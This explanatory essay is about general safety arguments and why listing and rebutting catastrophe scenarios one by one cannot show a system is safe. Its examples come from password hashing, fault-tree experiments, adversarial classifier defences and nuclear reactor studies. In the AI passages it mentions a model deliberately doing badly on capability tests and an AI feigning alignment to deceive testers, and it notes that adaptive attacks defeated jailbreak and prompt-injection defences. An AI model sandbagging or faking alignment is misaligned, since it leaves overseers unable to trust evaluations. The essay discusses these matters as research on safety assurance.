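# How to argue that a catastrophe cannot happen when there are too many scenarios to answer one by one

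## What is a general safety argument?

A safety argument aims to show that a system will not cause some kind of harm. For a familiar machine, engineers usually make this argument by working through the ways the machine can fail. For example, a brake line can leak, so they fit a second one. This works when the possible failures are few and experience has already revealed most of them. Nuclear reactors, particle colliders, software on the open internet and advanced AI systems are harder cases, because there may be more routes to disaster than anyone can write down, and some of those disasters would leave no chance to try again. A general safety argument concludes that none of the failures in a stated range will happen, or that their combined probability is low, without examining each one.

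General safety arguments are needed because showing that something is safe takes a different kind of argument from showing that it is dangerous. A catastrophe scenario is a specific chain of events that ends in a catastrophe, and the scenario space is the collection of all such chains, including those nobody has thought of. One scenario is enough to show danger if every step in it can happen, but showing safety requires ruling out every scenario in the space. Someone who refutes a hundred scenarios has still not ruled out the rest. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the danger from AI as many different routes, any one of which could lead to disaster.

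*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains the asymmetry for computer security by dividing all systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that will not. A break-in proves that a system is in the second group, but years without one can't prove that it is in the first, because a break-in may still happen later. A claim limited to a set period, such as a year, can be confirmed, but only once the period is over. Researchers who test AI systems have the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

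According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a system has a hidden dangerous capability. Herley goes further and criticizes the claim "this is insecure" because no observation could ever refute it. He used a six-letter lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password was safe but certainly doesn't support the claim that it was unsafe.

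### Hiding the password file, and doing without it

A small example of how one argument can cover many scenarios comes from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. A computer has to check passwords, so its designer keeps a file of them. An attacker might read the file, so the designer moves it to a protected part of the disk. The attacker might get around the protection, so the designer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else, then perhaps encrypts the key too. Yudkowsky calls this method of imagining an attack and then blocking it "ordinary paranoia".

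Seven hidden keys are little safer than two, because the chances of losing them are not independent. An attacker who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to read the other keys too. Each layer of hiding also adds code, which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

The better design runs each new password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse, and stores only the result. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored one. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the login program will accept, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

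Real systems went through the same change. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, recount that the first version of the Unix operating system kept unencrypted passwords in a heavily protected file, as earlier shared computers had done. On one of those earlier machines, at MIT in the early 1960s, an administrator was editing the password file while a colleague edited the daily message that greeted users. A software fault swapped their temporary files, and every terminal printed the password file at login. Passwords could also leak through backup tapes, because anyone holding a tape could read it. Unix then switched to storing only an encrypted form of each password.

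A structural impossibility argument is a general safety argument that rests on a feature of the system, or of nature, that every scenario would have to violate. Every scenario in which a thief reads a password out of the file needs the password to be in the file, and the later design keeps it out. That rules out the stolen tape, the bribed administrator, and the greeting turning into the password file. Probably no one at MIT would have listed the last of these as a threat, but the argument covers it without anyone having to think of it.

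An argument's scope is the systems, conditions and kinds of harm it applies to. This argument has a narrow scope, which excludes password guessing. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely and found that 2,831, or 86 percent, were very short, were simple strings of letters, or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names. Hashing gives little protection to a user whose password is a first name, since an attacker with the file can hash every first name and look for a match.

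It also has assumptions, which are statements it needs but does not establish. The obvious one is that nobody can reverse the hash, but others are easier to miss. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that tried to prevent bad passwords by issuing random strings of eight lower-case letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years on the computer they used. But the random number generator had so few starting values that a friendly attacker tried every password it could produce in about a minute of machine time. The people running the installation had assumed, presumably without writing it down, that every string was a possible password.

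### The story about why the system is safe

Yudkowsky thinks a system's security rests on "a story about why that system is safe", and he wants that story to consist of neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify because it only restates the hope. He replaces it with two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (roughly, it is as unpredictable as a fair pick from 2⁵⁰ possibilities), and no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 quadrillion, a trillion guesses at such a password would succeed about one time in 1,100. The limit of a trillion guesses is supported by three further statements: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these limits allow just under 800 billion guesses.

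Writing the story this way lets us check it, and it has a hole. The one-second rule limits only an attacker who guesses through the login program. Someone who has copied the file of hashes can guess as fast as his own machine will run. Morris and Thompson's computer took 1.25 milliseconds per guess, or 800 guesses a second, and hardware has become enormously faster since. So the limit on guessing holds only if the file stays secret, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to make unnecessary. Hashing still helps a great deal, because a thief no longer gets every password at once. Yudkowsky keeps the protection on the file as a second line of defence.

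The encyclopedia entry *Security Mindset* on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI risk, says that a good argument of this sort must rest on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and reach a conclusion that guarantees something meaningful. But an argument with fewer assumptions isn't always better, since two true assumptions are better than one false one, as the MIRI dialogue acknowledges.

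Researchers have made similar arguments about AI. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes "inability arguments", which conclude that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, even on servers that nobody monitors. The argument's scope depends on which settings count as realistic, and a critic will want to know who decides. A narrower version concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers would reject. It holds that scheming cannot cause harm unless the system has both stealth and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that the argument contains no proof that every route to harm requires those abilities. Until somebody supplies that proof, the requirement is a guess about what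 all the scenarios have in common. The paper examines a fuller safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), which addressed this problem by going through the risk pathways after all and adding controls.

The evidence also poses a problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason to do badly on tests designed to detect that awareness. Reading a poor score as inability therefore already assumes that the model lacks the ability.

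Individual scenarios are still useful to someone who has a general argument, because they can test it. Any scenario that ends in disaster should contradict at least one step of the argument. If a scenario contradicts none, the argument is wrong. People may stop checking once the argument sounds good enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) repeats a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a logically compelling case for safety can mask plausible failures that nobody has examined.

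### Approved lists and forbidden lists

Designers can also remove assumptions by choosing what a system does by default. A forbidden list, or blacklist, blocks actions already known to be harmful and allows everything else. It protects the system only if it includes every harmful action, which is a claim about the entire scenario space. An approved list, or whitelist, allows only actions that someone has approved. Its safety depends on those actions being harmless, alone and in combination, but people can at least inspect them. Omissions from an approved list are also easier to notice, because users complain when a harmless action is blocked, whereas a harmful action missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

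Yudkowsky applies this to AI systems that might discover new capabilities while running. He would have the system wait for an operator's approval, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator watching and objecting in time. He treats the speed of self-improvement the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain much power overnight, he answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. Instead, improvement should be measured, and once it passes a set amount, the system should be suspended until a programmer has checked it. Safety then no longer depends on an assumption about how fast AI can improve, but it still depends on the measurement being right and the suspension working.

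The drawback is that the system does less. In Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the general-purpose system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code with the care they insist on. The fraction is surely rhetorical, but the trade-off is real, and it is worse for an AI product that people buy because it can do things nobody specified in advance.

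### Impossible, impossible if, and improbable

The conclusions of general safety arguments differ in strength. The strongest is that the catastrophe is impossible, with no conditions attached. For example, a battery cannot release more energy than it holds, so no chain of events can make the battery alone produce a larger explosion. Few conclusions about real systems are this strong, and even this one depends on conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested so thoroughly that people rarely list it as an assumption.

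Much more often, an argument can show only that the catastrophe is impossible if stated assumptions hold. Proofs in cryptography work this way. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line, is provably secure if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Herley notes that a proof can't add anything that wasn't already in its premises, and that it applies to actual events only if we also assume something about how its formal statements match reality. He adds that some wrong assumptions never come to light. If designers wrongly assume that an attacker can do something, no observation will ever correct them, and they will keep a defence they never needed. A successful attack will correct designers who wrongly assumed it was impossible, but if the harm is catastrophic, the correction comes too late to prevent it.

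The remaining kind of conclusion is that the catastrophe is less probable than a stated figure. The best-known figure comes from commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, or fewer than one such failure per billion flight-hours on average. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites this figure as an analogy but declines to set a similar one for AI alignment, the work of keeping the aims and behaviour of capable AI systems compatible with human values. He argues that alignment researchers have neither the accident statistics nor the well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

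A probability also depends on where the events come from. The MIRI dialogue describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to find one on purpose. Calling misbehavior "practically impossible" is therefore correct if the inputs are random, but may be wrong if an adversary chooses them. Nuclear engineers use a similar phrase, "practically eliminated", for both accidents that are physically impossible and accidents that are, with high confidence, extremely unlikely, so readers should ask which meaning is intended.

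### The main kinds

People who want to cover a whole scenario space have a handful of methods to choose from:

- An argument from nature's record holds that natural processes have already produced the same conditions many times without the catastrophe.
- A proof shows, from a mathematical description of the system, that no sequence of its steps reaches a bad state, often by way of an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.
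- Engineers can design a danger out by removing the material, the energy or the ability that every scenario would need.
- A bound on harm limits how much damage a system can do, whatever form the damage takes.
- A statistical argument infers from a record of tests or use that the failure rate is probably below some figure.
- A safety case joins several such arguments, with their evidence, into one claim about a particular system in a particular use.

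## Why does answering scenarios one at a time not show that a system is safe?

A team that uses none of these methods can't show that a system is safe just by listing every catastrophe scenario it can think of and giving a reason why each one won't happen. Each correct answer does remove a worry, and engineers make ordinary machines safer in much this way. But small doubts about the answers add up, and people underestimate how much their list leaves out. A process that searches for failures can find some that would never turn up by chance. People also tend to list the scenarios they can answer, and repairing one failure can create another.

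### Two hundred rebuttals

Suppose the team has listed 200 scenarios and is 99.9 percent sure of its rebuttal to each. Suppose also that the rebuttals are independent, meaning that an error in one would tell us nothing about the others. The chance that all 200 are correct is then 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong:

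1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181

The 18 percent is the probability that at least one of the team's rebuttals is wrong. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, because a scenario the team had no good reason to dismiss may still be very unlikely. To bring the 18 percent down to 1 percent, the team would have to be 99.995 percent sure of every rebuttal, which allows about one error in 20,000. If it were only 99 percent sure of each, the chance of at least one error would be 87 percent.

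Real rebuttals are rarely independent. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 0.1 percent to 20 percent. It is 0.1 percent if the rebuttals are either all right or all wrong, for example because all 200 rely on the claim that the system has no internet connection and nothing else in them could be wrong. It is 20 percent if no two rebuttals can be wrong at once, because the 200 chances of error of 0.1 percent then add up. The second case is hard to imagine in practice, and assuming independence already gives a figure close to 20 percent.

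The chance of an error somewhere falls as the rebuttals share more assumptions. If ten assumptions each support twenty rebuttals, and the team is 99.9 percent sure of each assumption, that chance is about 1 percent. The average number of wrong rebuttals is 0.2 in all of these cases, but sharing makes the errors occur together. A list that contains any error contains 1.1 on average if the rebuttals are independent, and 200 if they all depend on one assumption.

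If every rebuttal depends on the same assumption, the team might as well drop the list and defend that assumption directly, which would give it a general safety argument. People disagree about how far the rebuttals to different AI catastrophe scenarios share assumptions in this way.

A list of rebuttals fails if any one of them is wrong, so it is more reliable when the errors tend to occur together. Dependence has the opposite effect on backup systems, because a set of backups fails only if every one of them does. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The electrical cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Multiplying five small failure probabilities together would have greatly underestimated the chance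 of losing all five systems.

### How sure is 99.9 percent?

The arithmetic assumes that the team's confidence is accurate, but it is probably too high. Slovic and colleagues report three experiments in which people chose between two answers and then gave the odds that they were right. In the first, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common. In the second, another 40 answered the same kind of question after a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds. In the third, 42 more answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, which correspond to being 99.9 percent sure, they were right 81, 84 and 88 percent of the time in the three experiments, respectively.

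If a team's rebuttals were right 88 percent of the time, about 24 of the 200 would be wrong. That comparison is probably too harsh, since these were quick answers to quiz questions and a team may spend months on a rebuttal. But experts can be overconfident too. In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range he thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their errors had been independent, seven well-judged ranges would all have missed only once in 128 tries. However, the engineers were all predicting the same embankment, so they may have made the same mistake about the clay.

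The engineers who built the Teton Dam in Idaho dealt with many serious problems one at a time during construction, and they were certain that they had solved them. The dam collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed their unwarranted confidence. At the time, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. That rate would have been a useful check on the engineers' confidence because it covers failures from every cause, including causes that nobody had identified beforehand.

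### The car that will not start

Even 200 perfect rebuttals cover only 200 scenarios. The unlisted remainder is the set of scenarios that the list leaves out, together with their probability. A careful team will allow for it, perhaps by adding an entry for "other causes" and estimating how much of the risk belongs there. Psychologists have tested how well people make that estimate, using the example of a car that won't start.

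*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people's estimates change with the way a fault tree is drawn up. A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. In the experiment on cars that fail to start, the full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting failures belonged to each branch.

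Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Ignitions can still fail when the diagram has no ignition branch, so people who saw a tree without that branch should have put those failures under "all other problems". If they had done the same for all three missing branches, their figure for "other" would have equalled the sum of the full-tree figures for "other" and those three branches.

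| Who saw the cut tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had moved everything | "Other" as people estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39 percent of all failures to the branches missing from the cut tree in the first row. Students who saw that cut tree moved only about a sixth of this share to "other". In the second row, students moved a little over a quarter of the missing branches' share. The rest went to the branches they could still see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26 percent to 43 percent when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed.

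The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little unfair, because the mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing probability, while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. But the mechanics still left more than half of it in the wrong place, even though they worked in the field every day. The groups were small (13 mechanics saw the full tree), so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

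The experiment shows that people's estimate of the remainder depends heavily on what somebody else chose to put in the diagram. It doesn't show which group was right about cars, because the expected figures come from people who saw the full tree, and their estimates may also have been wrong. In a second study, the same researchers found the same pattern, and people who saw a cut tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all. For a safety argument, this mistake is worse than overestimating the battery's share, because leaving out causes made the whole danger look smaller.

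### Why people underestimate the remainder

Later researchers have mostly accepted the effect and argued about its cause. Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (1994). The first is availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind, which would favour the causes the diagram names. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs, since people might reasonably count a corroded battery cable as a battery problem or as something else. The third is credibility, the idea that people may assume whoever drew the tree included the causes that matter.

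*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) argues that these earlier explanations cannot fully account for a broader pattern. In its account, people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. With seven branches, "other" starts at 14 percent, and with four it starts at 25 percent. This starting point depends only on the number of branches, but the right probability for "other" depends on which branches the researchers removed.

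Equal shares can't explain all the car results, since both groups of students saw four branches but gave quite different figures for "other". But the account predicts that people who know more will be less biased, and two of the paper's five studies found this. Another study found the bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that develops methods for asking people for probabilities.

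In 2025, Ding and Feldman found support for the broader pattern when they repeated a set of 2003 experiments on how dividing possibilities into categories affects people's estimates. Those experiments were separate from the car experiment but concern the same suspected cause. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, with weaker effects, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, the replication paper, describes the effect as more dependent on context than Ding and Feldman had expected. So it would be a mistake to multiply every "other" category by three based on the car figures.

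If people do start from equal shares, a team with 200 scenarios and one entry for everything else would start that entry at about half a percent, before considering what might be in it. Splitting each scenario into two would roughly halve that figure, although the team would have learned nothing. This is an extrapolation, since the car trees were far shorter, but it suggests that a long list can make unlisted scenarios seem unlikely just because the list is long.

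The scenarios missing from a list also include combinations of those on it. Two hundred scenarios form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three, and a team that considers scenarios one at a time will examine none of these combinations. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Someone could have reviewed the cargo compartment and the controls separately without noticing the connection. Engineers have methods for finding more of these omissions, but they first have to accept that the list probably leaves out more than it seems to.

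### A googol of bad inputs

A team might concede all this and reply that anything missing from a long list must at least be very rare. For random events, that could be good enough. In the one-kilobyte program from the MIRI dialogue, for example, the 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, but they are only about one in 10²³⁰⁸ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ (about 10²⁴⁰⁸) possible inputs. If the program had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one of them was bad would be less than one in 10²²⁸¹.

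A search can be far faster. Suppose the program misbehaves whenever the first 958 bytes of the input match a particular sequence, whatever the other 42 bytes are, so there are about fourteen googols of bad inputs. Suppose also that the program checks the bytes one at a time and takes slightly longer each time another one matches. An attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that took longest, and move on to the second byte. This requires at most 958 × 256 inputs, or about 245,000. At a billion inputs a second, the search takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

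The attacker succeeds because he can see after each guess whether he is getting closer. Without that information he would have to guess at random, unless he could read the program and work out the sequence from the code. Whichever method he uses, bad inputs remain the same small share of all inputs. Years of testing with random inputs would have supported the true claim that failures are rare, but their rarity would not have stopped him.

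Yudkowsky's security expert says that the adversary matters less than optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes. A person with bad intentions is one example, but any process that tries variations and keeps those that bring it closer to some result can lead a system into states its designers never considered. An AI system may run such a search itself while pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky argues that designers should build a system that never searches for something harmful, rather than let it search and try to make sure it finds nothing.

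### Defences for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, documents this problem unusually clearly. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Attackers usually find such changes using the gradient, a calculation that shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, calculates the gradient again, and repeats. This works better than trying random changes.

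Many researchers designed defences that appeared to stop these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine lacked a mathematical guarantee but claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, often unintentionally. The altered pictures that fooled the classifier still existed and were only harder to find by the standard method.

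Some of these defences passed each picture through a filter that barely changed it but had no usable gradient. The attackers ran the filter normally but left it out when calculating the gradient. Because the filter changed so little, this gradient was accurate enough to follow. Other defences changed the picture or the network at random, so that each gradient calculation pointed in a different direction. The attackers averaged over many random draws. Still others ran the picture through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The attackers restated the problem in different variables that avoided the long calculation.

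Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker. In the six complete breaks, classifiers that normally label at least three quarters of pictures correctly did so for only 0 to 9 percent of the altered ones. The designers of three of these defences had proposed combining them with extra training, but the figures are for the defences alone. The other two of the nine defences did not rely on a useless gradient. One trained the classifier on altered pictures, and its accuracy under attack was 47 percent. That is poor for a classifier, but consistent with what its designers had claimed.

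Seven of the defences in these papers appeared to stop known attacks but failed against new ones, which shows why tests against known attacks gave so little assurance. However, nine papers from one conference can't establish that every defence will fail.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. For example, an attack that takes many steps should do better than an attack that takes one, and an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed. If a test shows otherwise, the attack is probably getting stuck, and the defence may be weaker than it looks. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) concluded that it was not, because some defences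 with useless gradients don't reliably show any of the signs.

Language-model defences have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defences, got past protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections are hostile instructions placed in material the model reads.

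### Answerable scenarios and new failures

Even when a team tries to write an honest list, the way people come up with scenarios can bias it. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people who managed land on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. They had trouble imagining a flood that had never occurred. People are also most likely to have a defence ready for familiar dangers, so a list that draws on experience will tend to contain problems with known solutions.

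Incentives can add to this problem. A team that needs to finish a safety document has a reason to write down the scenarios it can answer and to call the others unrealistic or out of scope. If it does this every time, every scenario in the finished document will have an answer whether or not the system is safe, so readers can't conclude anything about safety from the fact that every scenario has an answer. The evidence for this effect of incentives is less direct than the evidence from the car experiment. A reader can test for it by asking the team which scenarios it considered and could not answer.

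People also leave a scenario off the list because it looks harmless. The MIRI dialogue borrows an example from the blog *Freedom to Tinker* about companies that sent automatic emails with donotreply@donotreply.com as the return address. They must have known they didn't own donotreply.com, and presumably thought nothing important would go there. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with messages that had bounced because the customer's address was wrong. Some bounced messages included the original text, such as bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have studied what might arrive at that address and judged whether it was dangerous, but using an address it controlled would have been safer.

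When a team finds a real failure, fixing it can create another. Dams and levees prevent many floods, so people feel safe enough to build more on the flood plain. Slovic and colleagues cite research which found that floods became rarer after dams were built, but so much more destructive that the average yearly loss increased. An engineer who checked only whether the levee would hold back a list of floods would miss this increase.

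If each repair creates half a new failure on average, a team that starts with 200 failures will need about 400 repairs before none are left. If each repair creates one new failure on average, the list gets no shorter, and above that rate it grows. The team can estimate the rate by recording which failures came from earlier repairs, but the estimate will cover only the failures it finds.

An essay from MIRI on why alignment is difficult describes a further problem with repairs. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until an AI system is highly capable, and behaviour that developers suppress in a weaker system may return in a stronger one. One such behaviour is pretending to be more aligned than it is to deceive the people who test it. The essay offers a guess that this behaviour might appear about as early as a typical serious problem, in which case about half of the serious problems would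 first appear after it. This estimate is based on admitted ignorance rather than data, so it deserves little weight.

According to the essay, researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in systems too weak to do serious harm. But this would help only if they predicted all the dangerous problems, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked in more capable systems. They would have to predict the problems first, and nobody can tell them which problems to predict.

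## Can a list of scenarios ever be complete enough?

People who defend a list of scenarios can claim that whatever it omits adds little to the risk, which is a weaker claim than that it omits nothing. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, applied this standard to a long list of reactor accidents. They thought such a list could never be mathematically complete, so they asked whether the analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

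An entry on a list can stand for a whole class of events. A cooling pipe can break in thousands of places, but if the emergency pumps can cope with a break of any size, one answer covers them all. The analysts have to choose the classes so that every important event belongs to one.

### Fault trees and unsafe commands

In a fault tree like the one for cars that won't start, engineers join causes with AND where the accident needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, explains how the fuel in a reactor core could melt. In outline, its explanation gives this tree:

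core melt = (loss of coolant AND emergency cooling fails) OR (transient AND (shutdown fails OR decay-heat removal fails))

A transient is an event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. Decay heat is the heat that radioactive fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. Engineers break each item down further until they reach parts whose failure rates they can estimate. They also draw event trees, which run forwards from an initial fault and branch according to whether each safety system works. At every AND in a fault tree, they can look for a common cause, like the fire that disabled all five cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

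Fault trees are less effective at finding accidents in which the important parts work as designed. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on commands. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as a misleading instrument.

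The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fits this pattern. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The emergency pumps started as they should, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument reading led them to think the system held too much water. Part of the core melted. In STPA's terms, the operators stopped a necessary command too soon.

Since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, STPA's questions cover every case for the commands in the diagram, but they don't cover commands missing from it. This matters for AI agents, which may write their own code or find their own tools and so act in ways the diagram doesn't show.

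### A box for every case

Yes-or-no questions can produce categories that leave nothing out, because every case has to fall on one side or the other. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses this method to classify the ways AI could harm a whole society. The first question is whether anyone in particular is responsible. If the harm comes from many creators and nobody is accountable for it, it belongs to the first type, diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, the type depends on what the creators expected and intended. If they didn't expect their system to have a large effect, the harm is classed as "bigger than expected". If they expected a large effect but no harm, it is "worse than expected". If they expected harm but didn't intend it, it is willful indifference. Intended harm is divided into weaponization by criminals and by states, which makes six types in all.

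The first type shows why the exercise is useful. A list of ways a rogue AI might attack people would probably omit this type, because it needs neither an attacker nor a malfunction.

An exhaustive division guarantees only that every scenario falls into a category. For example, dividing disasters into those that happen on a Tuesday and those that happen on other days is exhaustive, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Showing safety also requires an argument that covers everything in each category. That will be hard for effects that are "worse than expected", since that category consists of things its creators failed to foresee.

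### A step that every scenario needs

Sometimes all the scenarios share a step. Blocking that step blocks every scenario, and the probability of the catastrophe can't exceed the probability of the step. This is true however many scenarios there are and however they depend on one another.

A U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, for example, concluded that a nuclear reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel in its core melts. The fuel melts at about 5,000°F (2,760°C), and it can reach that temperature only if it produces heat faster than the coolant carries it away. So as long as the coolant removes heat fast enough, there is no large release, whether the accident began with a broken pipe, an earthquake or a saboteur. The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. If that figure is right, large releases can't be more frequent than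 that, even if we know nothing about how the building leaks or which way the wind is blowing.

A release may bypass this step, however, because used fuel stored at the plant also contains a lot of radioactivity and isn't in the core. The study's analysts judged that accidental releases from this fuel were unlikely and would be small in comparison, and the argument also depends on that judgment.

Blocking the step can also require a list. Keeping the fuel cool covers every scenario, but cooling systems can fail for many reasons, and the analysts had to go through those reasons to reach their estimate of one in 20,000. The argument is much stronger when a simple fact blocks the step. For example, a reactor of this type can't explode like an atomic bomb, however its pumps fail, because only 3 to 5 percent of its fuel is the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

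Nobody has identified a necessary step toward AI catastrophe that is as widely accepted as core melt is for nuclear accidents. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that nuclear risk assessment concentrates on events that could damage the core, while the risks from AI are broader and vaguer. The claim that harmful scheming requires stealth and situational awareness is an attempt to identify such a step, but it is unproven.

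### Testing the reactor list

WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents, remains one of the best tests of whether a list can be complete enough, because it can be checked against expert reviews and the later operation of reactors. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took three years and 70 person-years and cost about four million dollars. His team estimated the probabilities of the accident sequences it considered important, then calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The team estimated the chance of an accident that would soon kill ten or more people at about one in three million per plant per year.

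Lewis's group reviewed the study three years later. It asked whether Rasmussen's team had understood reactors well enough to list every significant sequence, and looked for evidence in what had happened since. In those three years, nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the list had omitted major accidents, early signs of them might have appeared, but the group recognized none, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire.

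Some members concluded that missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had what the group called a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

The reviewers were much harsher about the numbers. Rasmussen's team had said its result could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and the reviewers thought that range was too small. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, and they were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team claimed. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In one of the two designs, an automatic pump trip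 cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many reactors didn't have that feature in 1975.

Still, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the estimates were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the review by withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (18 January 1979).

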